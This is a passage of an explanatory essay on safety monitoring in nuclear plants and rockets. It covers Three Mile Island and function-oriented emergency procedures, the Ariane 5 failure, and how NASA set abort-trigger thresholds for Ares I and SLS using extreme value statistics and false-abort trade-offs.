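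The crew had other evidence of a leak. One plant procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F. But a valve there usually leaked slightly, so the operators were used to a hot pipe. About ten minutes into the accident, an alarm reported high water in the sump of the containment building, the concrete structure around the reactor. After an hour, the pumps that circulated the cooling water began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators turned them off. Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. One operator testified that they did so because they could think of nothing else to do. Nearly another hour passed before the crew restored the full flow of emergency water, and up to two-thirds of the core was uncovered.

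The accident was a failure of diagnosis, and the outcome-based trigger did better than the operators who overrode it. But the operators were also protecting an outcome. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a steam cushion the pressure is hard to control and the system may be damaged. Like a limit on pressure, a limit on the pressurizer's level applies whatever the cause. The operators mistakenly put that limit ahead of keeping the core covered.

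### From lists of accidents to safety functions

Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that, before the accident, operators could choose a procedure only after working out what had happened. Even a crew that made the right diagnosis got little help from the procedure if the equipment it named was broken or unavailable.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) review *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) calls these procedures event-oriented. Engineers wrote one for each accident analysed in the plant's safety report, and most of those accidents began with a single fault. Real accidents combine faults with operator errors and unusual starting conditions. Three Mile Island combined the loss of the main pumps, the stuck relief valve and two closed valves that kept emergency water from the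 steam generators for the first eight minutes. A list of 20 single faults yields 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so writing a separate procedure for every combination is impractical. In one reactor design the IAEA describes, breaks in the steam system alone had 20 entry signals leading to 11 procedures.

The alternative is to write procedures around the plant's present condition. Operators rarely need to know the full history of an accident to decide what to do next. The IAEA distinguishes three types of these procedures. Symptom-oriented procedures link each abnormal reading to an action. Function-oriented procedures combine the readings that bear on one safety function, such as removing heat from the core. State-oriented procedures combine the readings for all the functions into a single description of the plant. All three are outcome-based, and in practice they overlap.

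The function-oriented version depends on a short list of critical safety functions, which together are enough to prevent core damage and a release of radioactive material. Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, drew up such a list with the utilities that ran its plants. The Westinghouse Owners Group's *Emergency Response Guidelines* (1982) contain 19 restoration guidelines for six functions. The right-hand column applies the same functions to Three Mile Island.

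| Function | Problems covered by the guidelines | Signs at Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the chain reaction off | The core still generates nuclear power | None, as the reactor had shut down |
| Cool the core | The water around the core reaches its boiling point | Boiling from about 5½ minutes |
| Carry heat away | The steam generators lack water | Steam generators dry in under 2 minutes |
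| Protect the reactor vessel | The vessel cools too fast while under pressure | None mentioned by the Commission |
| Keep the containment sound | High pressure, radiation or water in the sump | Sump alarm after about 10 minutes |
| Maintain the amount of coolant | The pressurizer floods, or steam pockets form in the vessel | Rising level from the first minute, steam pockets from about 5½ minutes |

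A crew using this list would have had reason to act on several functions within ten minutes, even without suspecting the relief valve. But the comparison is biased in the guidelines' favor, because engineers wrote them with Three Mile Island in mind.

One objective of the NRC's programme was for operators to be able to control an accident "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event". But *Task HF4*, an NRC history of this work, records that plants were slow to meet this objective. Audits that began in 1984 found signs that many companies running plants were not developing or introducing the new procedures properly.

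The benefit is also uncertain. NRC's *Task I.C* reports an estimate that better procedures of all kinds would reduce core melts in pressurised-water reactors from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of reactor operation, with emergency procedures accounting for about three-quarters of the reduction. The analysts assumed that human error would fall by 30 per cent, so the estimate measures the effect of such a fall without showing that the procedures would achieve it.

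### How Westinghouse plants combine both kinds

Westinghouse kept diagnosis in its guidelines, which still include separate recovery plans for a loss of reactor coolant, a loss of steam or feedwater, and a ruptured steam generator tube. These plans now come later in the sequence, and a check on the safety functions runs in parallel with them.

Operators start with the same 47-step guideline after every reactor shutdown or emergency injection of water. They first confirm that the automatic systems have worked, and start by hand any that have not. At step 30 they make sure that the pressurizer's relief valves are closed, and if one won't close, they shut its backup valve. They begin to sort accidents by type only at step 32. At step 35 they start monitoring the six functions while continuing with the guideline. If they reach the end without a clear diagnosis, they return to step 21 and diagnose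 again.

The check at step 30 might not have helped at Three Mile Island, where the crew already believed that the valve was closed. The rule for stopping the emergency pumps would have been more useful. Under the Westinghouse Owners Group guidelines, operators may stop them only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The pressure in the cooling loop is above a set value and is steady or rising.
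- The pressurizer level is above a set value.
- The water is below its boiling point by a set margin.
- The steam generators have enough water, or enough is flowing into them.

When the operator at Three Mile Island cut the flow, only the pressurizer level clearly met the rule's condition for doing so. The pressure was falling, the steam generators were dry, and the water was about a minute from boiling. The rule would have kept the pumps running, even though it doesn't mention a relief valve. It still uses the pressurizer level, but that reading alone is no longer enough to justify cutting the flow.

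The IAEA describes a function-oriented system that combines the two sets of procedures. An operator, or someone not involved in running the plant, goes through charts called status trees. Each tree shows, from instrument readings, whether one function is safe. If all are safe, the person starts again with the first tree. If a function is under threat, the crew stops any event-specific recovery and follows a procedure to restore that function. Once it is safe, they diagnose the accident again and may switch to a different recovery plan.

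In this arrangement, the outcome-based layer takes priority over the cause-based one, but the cause-based layer handles most of the response. According to the IAEA, a restoration procedure need not be the best response to the accident, as long as it keeps the plant safe until the crew knows enough to choose a better one. A wrong diagnosis is then less dangerous, because the crew will abandon it when a function begins to fail.

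Engineers have to choose the readings that represent each function and set the limits in advance. They also have to choose functions that interfere with each other as little as possible, since an action that restores one might otherwise harm another. The operators at Three Mile Island faced such a conflict when they cut the flow of water to protect the pressurizer.

### Accidents that look alike

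The change drew an objection from within the US review of the new guidelines. In *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines. Volume I*, the consultancy Wood-Leaver and Associates accepts that symptom- and function-oriented procedures could work in theory, but warns that different accidents can produce the same symptoms. Operators who look at only a few functions may be unable to tell the accidents apart and may respond ineffectively.

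Falling pressure in a reactor's cooling loop can come from a leak into the containment building or from a ruptured tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water into the steam system and possibly out of the plant. In both cases the core needs water. But with a ruptured tube, the crew also has to isolate the damaged steam generator and lower the reactor's pressure to reduce the flow through the break. If the crew only keeps the core covered, the water it adds may keep escaping through the ruptured tube.

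The reviewers looked for such cases by drawing event trees that trace an accident through each main operator action and list the symptoms at every stage. An analyst can then check whether the guidelines lead to the right action on each branch. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency-procedure guidelines. Volume II* applies this method to the Westinghouse guidelines, but Westinghouse had not yet finished the details of its function restoration guidelines. The objection therefore identifies a real risk but does not show how often the finished guidelines would fail.

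A later incident supports both sides. In March 1993 a steam generator tube ruptured at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) describes how the crew twice reached the step that checks for a rupture while the radiation monitors were not in alarm. The crew had been trained to follow procedures strictly, so they did not repeat the check. They had realised by then that a tube had ruptured, but the procedures did not lead them to the right recovery plan. They chose to enter a function restoration guideline, which let them deal with the loss of coolant and gave them another chance to diagnose. When the radiation alarms returned, the crew confirmed the rupture through the procedures.

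The function-based layer kept the plant safe while the diagnosis was wrong, as its designers intended. But the operators turned to that layer because they already suspected the cause, not because the procedures directed them to it.

### How much judgement crews still exercise

In the Westinghouse guidelines, "diagnosis" means finding the guideline that fits the plant's present state, and operators need not identify the cause. If this were all they had to do, a computer could run the procedures, but simulator studies suggest that crews do much more. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied the role of diagnosis under highly prescriptive procedures and found that operators had to form their own picture of the accident and plan for aspects that the procedures did not fully cover.

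Massaiu brings together three later studies from the Halden Human-Machine Laboratory in Norway, where licensed crews handled emergencies on a full simulator of a pressurised-water reactor. In the first, 14 Swedish crews faced a ruptured steam generator tube without the usual radiation readings, a scenario based on Palo Verde. Nine went beyond the written procedures to reach the right recovery plan. In this study's complicated scenarios, most crews that made their own decisions succeeded, while crews that strictly followed the procedures failed, usually because they ran out of time.

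The second study tested five crews from three US plants, where crews customarily follow procedures more strictly. One scenario involved a leak outside the containment building that no step in the procedures could stop. Massaiu lists 13 extra things the crews noticed, discussed or tried, and each crew did between 1 and 12 of them. In another scenario, the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. The two strictest crews relied on emergency injection for 118 and 137 minutes, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the others, and only those two cooled the reactor vessel too far.

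These results do not show that crews should generally ignore procedures. The researchers designed the US scenarios so that following procedures literally would cause trouble at critical moments, which gave flexible crews an advantage. With five crews, differences in skill could also explain much of the result. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them.

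In the third study, researchers counted every deliberate action by six Swedish crews that the current procedure step did not call for, and judged its effect on safety. About 60 per cent of these actions helped. Crews that took more of them did not perform better overall, but crews with a higher share of successful actions tended to. Massaiu attributes the poor decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and limited experience of how the plant behaves in unusual accidents. A typical training session covers only about the first hour after a fault, when the written guidance is most detailed.

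US plants also have a shift technical adviser, a post created after Three Mile Island to give the crew an independent view. Massaiu reports that in practice advisers often help the crew comply with the procedures instead of questioning them. The person best placed to notice a wrong diagnosis may therefore be following the same procedures as the crew.

Function-based procedures reduce the need for diagnosis most at the start of an accident. The early steps, such as confirming the shutdown and supplying water, suit almost any cause. Later, the crew has to stop leaks and stabilize the plant with whatever equipment still works, and the right action depends more on what has failed.

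### When one response suits every cause

The same pattern explains why engineers in different industries disagree about diagnosis. A monitor can ignore the cause without loss if the same response is best for every cause. A reactor should shut down no matter what has made it dangerous, and the cause-based anticipatory trips also end in a shutdown. A crew capsule should leave a failing rocket no matter which part has failed, and a spacecraft can often wait in safe mode while engineers investigate. An airliner has no equivalent response because it has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, and an action that saves it from one fault may make another worse.

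The value of a diagnosis can be written as a difference between two costs:

**value of knowing the cause = average cost of the best single response − average cost when each cause gets its own best response**

If one response is best for every cause, the two costs are equal and the diagnosis is worth nothing.

In a hypothetical example, an airliner's gauges show less fuel in the left wing than in the right. In 95 per cent of such cases, the left engine has used more fuel. The crew can open a valve that lets both engines draw from the right wing, and the flight continues normally. In the other 5 per cent, fuel is leaking on the left, and opening the valve may drain the right wing too. The crew can avoid this by keeping the valve closed and diverting to the nearest airport.

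| Response | Cost if fuel use is uneven | Cost if there is a leak | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the valve | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Always divert | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Choose correctly each time | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

A monitor that ignores the cause should always divert, which gives an average loss of 10. A perfect diagnosis reduces the average loss to 0.5, an improvement of 9.5.

Real diagnoses are less reliable. Suppose the crew mistakes uneven fuel use for a leak 1 time in 20 and misses 1 leak in 10. The average loss is about 5.9, which is still better than always diverting. If they miss 1 leak in 5, it rises to about 10.9, and they would do better not to diagnose at all. The argument for ignoring causes therefore depends on how much the best responses differ and how often people or programs get the cause wrong when it matters most.

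The example also assumes that diverting is always possible and has little downside. If the nearest airport is three hours away, there may be no single response that suits every cause.

Even a reactor can only partly stop. At Three Mile Island the shutdown succeeded within seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6 per cent as much as before the shutdown. The crew had to keep removing that heat for hours, during which the accident happened. Function-based procedures are a compromise suited to this stage. Operators have to identify which function is failing, because each needs a different response, but they can often restore it without knowing why it failed.

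### Ariane 5's first flight

A cause-based response can also create an emergency in a vehicle that is flying normally. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One was in use and the other was a running spare with identical hardware and software.

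1. About 37 seconds after the launch sequence began, software in each unit tried to convert a number to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and was too large.
2. The software treated this error like any other and shut down the unit's processor. The spare failed first, and the active unit failed one data cycle later, a period of 72 milliseconds.
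3. The main computer could not switch to a working unit. It received a diagnostic message from the active one and interpreted it as flight data.
4. In response to this false data, the computer swivelled the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore off the boosters.
5. The break in the links to the boosters triggered the self-destruct system.

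The calculation that failed was needed only to align the units on the launch pad, but it continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an old requirement from Ariane 4. That rocket gained horizontal speed more slowly, so the number had stayed within range. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload. They believed the other three could not grow too large.

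According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, the programme's engineers designed the shutdown rule for random hardware failures, in which one unit breaks and its spare still works. Switching off the broken unit is sensible in that case. But a software error affects both units, so the rule switched off two healthy ones. They could not restart in flight because a rocket's orientation is too hard to recalculate once lost.

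A monitor that watched only the rocket's path and orientation would have had no reason to act at that moment. The Board suggests that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates. That would have been harmless here, since the failed calculation served no purpose, but a unit with broken hardware might supply estimates that steer the rocket off course. *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement by the European Space Agency, lists planned corrections that include switching off the alignment function after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

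The shutdown rule did not investigate causes. It gave every software error the same response, on the assumption that one response suited them all. Good outcome-based triggers rest on the same assumption, so the flight is not clear evidence in favor of outcome-based monitors. The assumption is sound for a reactor shutdown, which suits almost every cause, but switching to an identical spare suits only faults that the spare does not share.

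The self-destruct system, by contrast, was a true outcome-based monitor and worked correctly. It would have fired for any fault that tore the boosters away. It could only destroy a rocket that was already breaking up, so it limited the danger on the ground but could not save the flight.

### Hazards nobody named

An outcome-based monitor cannot respond to a hazard that nobody identified, such as the tank's toxic leak, because nobody has defined safe limits for the monitor to check.

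Engineers could include protection of the reactor vessel among the six Westinghouse functions only because they already knew how the vessel could be damaged. Emergency water keeps the core covered, but it is cold, and a steel vessel that cools too quickly under high pressure may crack. A crew monitoring only the other five functions could satisfy all of them and still damage the vessel. The strict crews at Halden cooled the vessel too far in an otherwise controlled emergency.

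Defining a hazard too broadly can also leave too little time to prevent it. During the Three Mile Island accident, hot metal in the core reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which exploded in the containment building that afternoon. A monitor that checked only containment pressure would detect such an explosion only after it had begun. To act beforehand, the monitor would have to measure hydrogen, so its designers would need to have anticipated that hazard.

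The list of functions also applies only until the core melts, because emergency procedures aim to prevent damage to the core. Plants then use separate guidelines to limit the release of radioactive material. Massaiu criticises the industry for writing these guidelines much like the emergency procedures, even though engineers can predict far less about how such an accident will develop and instruments may no longer work.

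A residual, which needs no list of faults or hazards, might have helped at Three Mile Island. The plant's superintendent of technical support, who arrived about 45 minutes into the accident, later told the President's Commission that he had never seen the pressurizer level so high while the pressure was low, and that the two had always behaved consistently. A residual based on that relationship could have revealed the abnormality within minutes, but it could not have shown the operators whether to add or drain water.

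## Setting thresholds: false alarms, missed detections and warning time

Escape from a failing rocket is one of the cases in which a single response suits almost every cause, so designers can do without a diagnosis. They still have to choose a threshold. If it is too low, the crew abandons a healthy rocket, and if it is too high, the crew leaves too late. NASA engineers have published how they approached this choice for Ares I, which was cancelled in 2010 without ever carrying a crew, and for the Space Launch System (SLS), which first carried astronauts in April 2026.

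### Why the rocket's rotation is enough

Hanson, Hill and Beard (2011), in *Launch Vehicle Failure Dynamics and Abort Triggering Analysis*, study failures that make a rocket lose control. The actuator that swivels an engine's nozzle may jam at its largest angle. Exhaust may burn through the side of a solid booster and push the rocket sideways. Faulty navigation or untested software may produce the wrong steering commands. Hanson and colleagues argue that nobody can be sure of detecting every failure by tracing it to its source. But these failures all tend to turn the rocket in ways that its guidance did not command, and the navigation system already measures rotation to steer. If the rocket turns faster than a healthy one ever would, the monitor can report a failure without identifying the cause, which engineers can work out after the flight.

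NASA had used this principle since its first crewed capsules. According to *Launch Vehicle Abort Analysis for Failures Leading to Loss of Control*, a longer version of the study, Project Mercury used a limit on the rotation rate to start an automatic escape. Apollo's Saturn V rocket had one limit for pitch and yaw (the nose swinging up and down or from side to side) and a higher one for roll. The pitch and yaw limit changed only once during the flight, and engineers had only enough computing power to check it against a few kinds of failure. The Ares I team could simulate thousands of flights and let the threshold vary with altitude, so it could be lower in calm parts of the flight than in rough ones.

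The team compared three measurements: the rotation rate, the difference between the actual and commanded rates, and the difference between the actual and commanded directions. The difference in rates generally worked best. The difference in direction caught the fewest failures, but it was sometimes the first to reveal a slow drift. Roll seldom mattered, because a rocket can usually reach orbit even if it is rolling.

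### Healthy limits and survival limits

The Ares I team placed the threshold just above the highest rotation rate that a healthy rocket would reach. A designer following the usual logic of a safe envelope could instead place it at the highest rate from which the capsule can still escape safely.

Hanson and colleagues give two reasons for not basing the threshold on the capsule's limits. In some parts of the flight, such a threshold could fall within the range of healthy flight, and the crew would abandon healthy rockets. In other parts, the capsule could tolerate far more rotation than a healthy rocket ever shows. Waiting for that limit would keep the crew on a rocket known to be failing and force them to escape under the worst conditions the capsule can withstand. The F-16's ground collision system can wait until the last moment because the pilot may still pull up, whereas a rocket that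 has lost control is unlikely to recover.

The resulting trigger is outcome-based, but its threshold marks a departure from normal behaviour, which is not always dangerous. High in the atmosphere, for example, the simulated healthy rockets never turned faster than about half a degree per second. A threshold just above that would end the mission over a rotation that Hanson and colleagues do not consider even a slight hazard, so they raised the threshold. They also suggest higher thresholds where the crew would have plenty of time to leave, so that a temporary problem can clear up by itself.

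### Fitting the extreme tail

The Ares I team aimed for about one false abort in a million flights. A false abort is a false alarm that makes the crew abandon a healthy rocket. The team simulated healthy flights, typically 2,000 at a time, with different winds, seasons, launch times and vehicle properties, then examined how fast the rocket turned at each altitude.

The team first assumed that these rates followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. This let them use the average and spread of the simulated rates to calculate a threshold that a healthy rocket should exceed only once in a million times. But when they ran 2,000 simulations again, changing only the random numbers, the thresholds caused false aborts. If the true rate had been one in a million flights, only about one batch in 500 would have contained any.

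Hanson and colleagues explain that a rocket's control system has a highly nonlinear response to disturbances, so extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. Near 120,000 feet, one of their 2,000 flights was about six standard deviations from the average. In a Gaussian distribution, such a value would occur about once in a billion flights.

The team switched to extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of rare floods. This method sets aside most of the data and fits a curve to the tail, which for Ares I meant the highest 5 per cent of values, or 100 out of 2,000. A larger share would let ordinary flights distort the fit, and a smaller one would leave too few points. The formula for the trigger uses four quantities:

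- *m* is the value that separates the top 5 per cent from the rest.
- *σ* is a scale parameter, which is larger when the tail stretches further.
- *ξ* is a shape parameter, which is larger when very extreme values are more common.
- *q* is the chance that a flight already in the top 5 per cent exceeds the trigger.

**trigger = *m* + (*σ*/*ξ*) × (*q*<sup>−*ξ*</sup> − 1)**

The Ares I team set the shape parameter to zero, which reduces the formula to

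**trigger = *m* + *σ* × ln(1/*q*)**

where ln is the natural logarithm.

To find *q*, a designer has to adjust the one-in-a-million target twice. The first adjustment accounts for a rocket's many chances to cross the threshold on its way up. Its rotation at 50,000 feet is nearly the same as at 50,010 feet, so these do not count as separate chances, but its rotation several thousand feet higher may be unrelated. The team estimated how far apart two altitudes must be before the correlation between the rotations there falls below about 0.5. In their illustration, this distance is 2,000 feet and the flight covers 200,000 feet, which makes 100 segments. The target for each segment is therefore a hundredth of the original, or one false abort in 100 million flights (10<sup>−8</sup>).

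The second adjustment is needed because *q* is a conditional probability. The curve describes only the top 5 per cent of flights, so an overall chance of 10<sup>−8</sup> corresponds to a *q* of 10<sup>−8</sup>/0.05, or 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Hanson and colleagues describe putting the target directly into the formula without this step. This makes the chance of a false abort 20 times lower than the target, but it also raises the trigger.

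Suppose that at one altitude the top 5 per cent of simulated flights turn faster than 1 degree per second, and that they exceed this value by 0.2 on average. With a shape parameter of zero, the best estimate of *σ* is that average, 0.2. The trigger is then 1 + 0.2 × ln(5,000,000), or 4.08 degrees per second. Without converting to a conditional probability, the trigger would be 4.68.

The same invented numbers show how a Gaussian threshold can fail. If the average rate is 0.5 degrees per second and the standard deviation is 0.3, a Gaussian distribution puts the one-in-a-million level at 1.93 degrees per second. Under the fitted tail, about one healthy flight in 2,000 would exceed that level at this altitude alone.

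### How far the fit can be trusted

In this example, the fastest rotation in 2,000 simulated flights would typically be about 2 degrees per second. The trigger is twice as high, where there are no data, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Changing the shape parameter from zero to 0.1 would raise the trigger to 8.35 degrees per second, and changing it to −0.1 would lower it to 2.57.

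The Ares I team ran into this problem. At some altitudes, one or two extreme flights changed the fitted shape parameter so much that the trigger spiked. Setting the parameter to zero everywhere removed the spikes but made the curve fit some of the data less well. If the true shape parameter in the example were 0.1, a trigger of 4.08 would cause over 400 times as many false aborts as intended.

The trigger calculated this way was still sometimes lower than the fastest rotation in the simulations, so the team made three further adjustments. They required a minimum gap between the trigger and the highest simulated value. They extended each high stretch of the trigger to neighbouring altitudes, in case a real rocket made the same movement slightly earlier or later. They also added an allowance for severe wind gusts, because the simulations included only light to moderate ones.

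The team chose the sizes of the first two adjustments by engineering judgement, so the final trigger no longer corresponds to an exact false abort rate. The rate of one in a million is better understood as the starting point of the design. The adjustments make false aborts rarer if the simulation is accurate, but nobody can calculate the rate if the real rocket behaves differently. Hanson and colleagues recommend test flights to check the simulation before a crew depends on the triggers.

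### The cost of a higher threshold

Hanson and colleagues argue that when a rocket is losing control, a higher threshold means fewer false aborts but also fewer successful escapes. The usual trade-off between false alarms and missed detections doesn't apply, they argue, because the rocket's rotation keeps growing and will eventually cross even a high threshold. By then, the rocket may be breaking up. In *Application of Fault Management Theory*, which describes how triggers are selected for SLS, Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson (2014) make the same point about any failure that drives a measurement steadily further from normal.

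Extending the invented example shows the size of the effect. A nozzle actuator jams, and the rotation rate grows by 4 degrees per second every second. The rocket breaks up 2.5 seconds after the jam. Once the trigger fires, it takes a total of 1 second for the computers to confirm the problem and the escape motor to build up thrust. The trigger must therefore fire within 1.5 seconds of the jam.

| False aborts allowed | Trigger (degrees per second) | Time until it fires (seconds) | Warning time to spare (seconds) |
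|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 flights | 3.16 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 3.62 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 1 in a million flights | 4.08 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 10 million flights | 4.55 | 1.14 | 0.36 |

Each tenfold reduction in false aborts costs a little over a tenth of a second. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how many escapes the delay would spoil. Let *F* be the chance per flight of a failure that requires escape and that the trigger detects, *A* the chance of a false abort, and *E* the share of escapes that succeed. Leaving out missed detections, which they consider much less likely, Hanson and colleagues estimate

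**chance of losing the crew ≈ (*F* + *A*) × (1 − *E*)**

False aborts appear in this formula because escape is itself dangerous. Suppose *F* is 1 in 1,000 and *E* is 70 per cent. Reducing false aborts from 1 in 100,000 flights to 1 in a million saves about 3 crews per million flights. But if the extra delay lowers *E* by more than about 0.3 percentage points, more crews are lost than saved. If crew safety were the only concern, a fairly generous allowance for false aborts might be best.

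The other concern is losing the mission to an unnecessary abort, which Lo and colleagues warn could endanger the whole programme. They put the cost of an SLS flight at perhaps up to a billion dollars. They note that astronauts have so far accepted high risks, and that designers have not lowered the thresholds so far that false aborts become likely. They say the right balance is still debated.

Designers can also detect failures sooner, without allowing more false aborts, by filtering the measurements less. The flight control system smooths its measurements, which removes some high peaks but delays the signal. The Ares I team compared smoothed and unsmoothed data at the same false abort probability. The unsmoothed data needed a higher threshold because healthy flights produced higher peaks, but the trigger still fired sooner and more simulated crews escaped.

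Another way is to combine measurements. A rocket that tips diagonally at 5 degrees per second turns at only about 3.5 in pitch and 3.5 in yaw, so separate triggers set at 4 would not fire. A trigger on the total rotation rate would fire, even if designers had to set it at 4.5 to allow for the larger totals in healthy flight. The Ares I team also combined rotation rate with the error in direction, but only for the part of the flight where air pressure on the rocket is greatest. In that part, the data for healthy flight were regular enough for a reliable fit, and the crew would have the least time.

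To estimate how many escapes would succeed, Hanson and colleagues simulated flights with a failure at a random moment and checked whether the crew left before the rocket broke up, hit the launch tower or passed some other limit. They acknowledge that random timing will probably miss the worst case, a failure at the moment of greatest load on the most heavily loaded flight. The estimated escape rate may therefore not reflect the danger in the few most dangerous seconds.

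### Precursors and engine shutdown limits

The SLS triggers for loss of control, which rely on rotation, can detect an explosion if the flight computers survive it, but only after it has begun. Designers therefore prefer triggers that detect a precursor, such as an abnormal engine temperature, because they give the crew more time to get away. Lo and colleagues explain that precursor triggers cannot replace the others because, except in a limited number of scenarios, no available technology can detect all precursors with certainty, and monitoring every way a part can fail would be too expensive. Some failures also develop too fast for any trigger to give enough warning.

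The warning time a crew needs depends on altitude. An explosion low in the atmosphere usually scatters more debris, and the capsule must be well clear of it. At very high altitude there is much less debris, and the capsule can often survive even if it has not yet escaped. For the SLS, engineers calculated tables that convert warning time into a chance of survival for each flight phase, under optimistic, pessimistic and most likely assumptions.

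The main engines are the clearest example of a precursor leading to a milder response. SLS uses the Space Shuttle's engines, which monitor themselves and shut down when a measurement passes a limit called a redline. For the rocket as a whole, these limits are cause-based, because each is set to detect trouble in one engine. Shutting that engine down can prevent it from exploding, and what the crew must do next depends on how many engines are still running and how far the rocket has climbed.

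| Engines shut down | Time of shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Near the start of the ascent | The rocket cannot reach the planned orbit, so the crew receives a warning and escapes later |
| One | Middle or end of the ascent | The flight continues to orbit |
| Two or more | Any time | The rocket recommends an immediate escape |

The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on when in the flight it occurs, even if the engine limit is the same. A needless shutdown soon after lift-off can end the mission, while one a few minutes later uses up a reserve but the capsule still reaches orbit.

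SLS also has messages for problems that do not require immediate escape. If the pressure in a propellant tank is unusual but not yet dangerous, the rocket sends the capsule a caution. If an escape will be necessary but not at once, it sends a warning, and the crew can choose the best moment to leave. The capsule's computers act automatically only on a recommendation for immediate escape. Because a caution does not trigger an abort, designers can set its threshold low to give early notice of a problem without causing more false aborts.

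If the ranges overlap so that a healthy engine and a failing one often give the same reading, any threshold will cause many false alarms or many missed detections. In that case, Lo and colleagues advise designers to monitor something else or add a second measurement. The SLS triggers generally require two measurements to agree, for much the same reason that process plants use voting sensors. Software first checks the readings for signs of corruption.

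### What one more trigger is worth

Each new trigger may save some crews, but it also brings its own false aborts. Lo and colleagues estimate the benefit of a trigger by working through a list of scenarios that would end the mission. For each scenario they multiply four quantities:

**crews saved per flight = *P* × *c* × *d* × *e***

*P* is the probability of the scenario on one flight, and *c* is the share of the scenario that the trigger covers. The detection rate *d* is the share of covered failures that the trigger detects, and *e* is the share of crews who escape after it fires. Firing earlier raises *e* because the crew has more time.

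In an invented scenario, a rocket failure has a probability of 0.001 per flight. An outcome-based trigger on the rocket's rotation applies to every such failure but fails to detect 1 per cent of them. When it detects one, 70 per cent of crews escape. The trigger saves 0.001 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.000693 crews per flight, or 693 per million flights.

The designers now consider adding a cause-based trigger that fires earlier. It detects only one type of fault, which accounts for 30 per cent of cases in the scenario. It misses 10 per cent of those faults, but when it fires, 95 per cent of crews escape. The outcome-based trigger remains in place for everything else.

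| Failures | Calculation | Crews saved per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Detected by the cause-based trigger | 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.95 | 256.5 |
| Not covered by the cause-based trigger | 0.001 × 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.70 | 485.1 |
| Covered by the cause-based trigger but missed | 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.99 × 0.70 | 20.8 |
| Total | | 762.4 |

The number of crews saved per million flights rises from 693 to about 762, a gain of about 69. Lo and colleagues advise against adding a trigger once the number of extra crews it would save approaches the number of missions it would end needlessly. By this rule, the new trigger is worth adding only if it causes fewer than about 70 false aborts per million flights. At that limit, about one in five of the aborts it starts would be false.

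The gain is much smaller than the 256.5 crews saved when the cause-based trigger fires first, because the outcome-based trigger would have saved most of them anyway. If *b* is the chance that the existing triggers would save the crew from a failure of this kind, the gain is

**gain = *P* × *c* × *d* × (*e* − *b*)**

Here *b* is 0.99 × 0.70, or 0.693, and the value of an early trigger depends strongly on it. If the rocket drifts slowly off course and 90 per cent of crews would escape without the new trigger firing, the gain falls to about 14 per million flights. If the rocket is about to explode and only 10 per cent would escape, the gain rises to about 230. Cause-based triggers are therefore most useful against failures that give little sign of danger until the last moment, if a reliable precursor exists.

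### What the calculation leaves out

The rule treats losing a crew and losing a mission as equally bad. A programme that considered losing a crew ten times worse would accept about 70 false aborts per 100,000 flights from the new trigger. A programme that counted only lives would accept more. If escaping from a healthy rocket killed the crew 1 time in 100, the trigger would save more crews than it killed until it caused about 700 false aborts per 100,000 flights. The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends as much on how a programme values crews and missions as on engineering.

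Ideally, designers would start with no triggers on the rocket, add the most useful one, recalculate the benefit of each remaining candidate and repeat until no candidate was worth its false aborts. Lo and colleagues found this too complex for the SLS schedule. Instead, they calculated the benefit of the whole set and credited each trigger with every failure it would detect first, a method they admit is somewhat misleading. In the invented scenario, this method would credit the cause-based trigger with saving 256.5 crews per million flights instead of 69, so a designer could accept nearly four times as many false aborts as the trigger's benefit justifies.

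A problem with the recommended procedure is that each trigger's gain depends on which one the designers choose first. If they had started with the cause-based trigger, it would have saved 256.5 crews per million flights, and adding the outcome-based one would have saved 506 more. The total is the same in either order, but neither trigger has a single correct value.

Such a calculation can understate the value of a backup trigger because it covers only scenarios that the analysts listed and gave a probability. A longer version of the study includes an example with made-up numbers, in which two early triggers each miss 5 per cent of failures and a backup fires later, when only 10 per cent of crews can escape. The backup accounts for less than 1 per cent of the crews saved. That figure excludes any crews the backup might save in unlisted failures, and detecting such failures is the main advantage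 claimed for outcome-based triggers.

Outsiders cannot check the results for SLS, because Lo and colleagues were not free to publish the real numbers. They also stress that the uncertainties are large. The probabilities of failure, the effects of an explosion and the warning times come from different teams, and each rests partly on engineering judgement.

### Since the first crewed flight

SLS flights have so far added little evidence about the thresholds. On Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight in November 2022, the abort monitoring system recorded no close calls. The flight could not have tested an escape because, according to NASA, the abort motor was not active without a crew on board.

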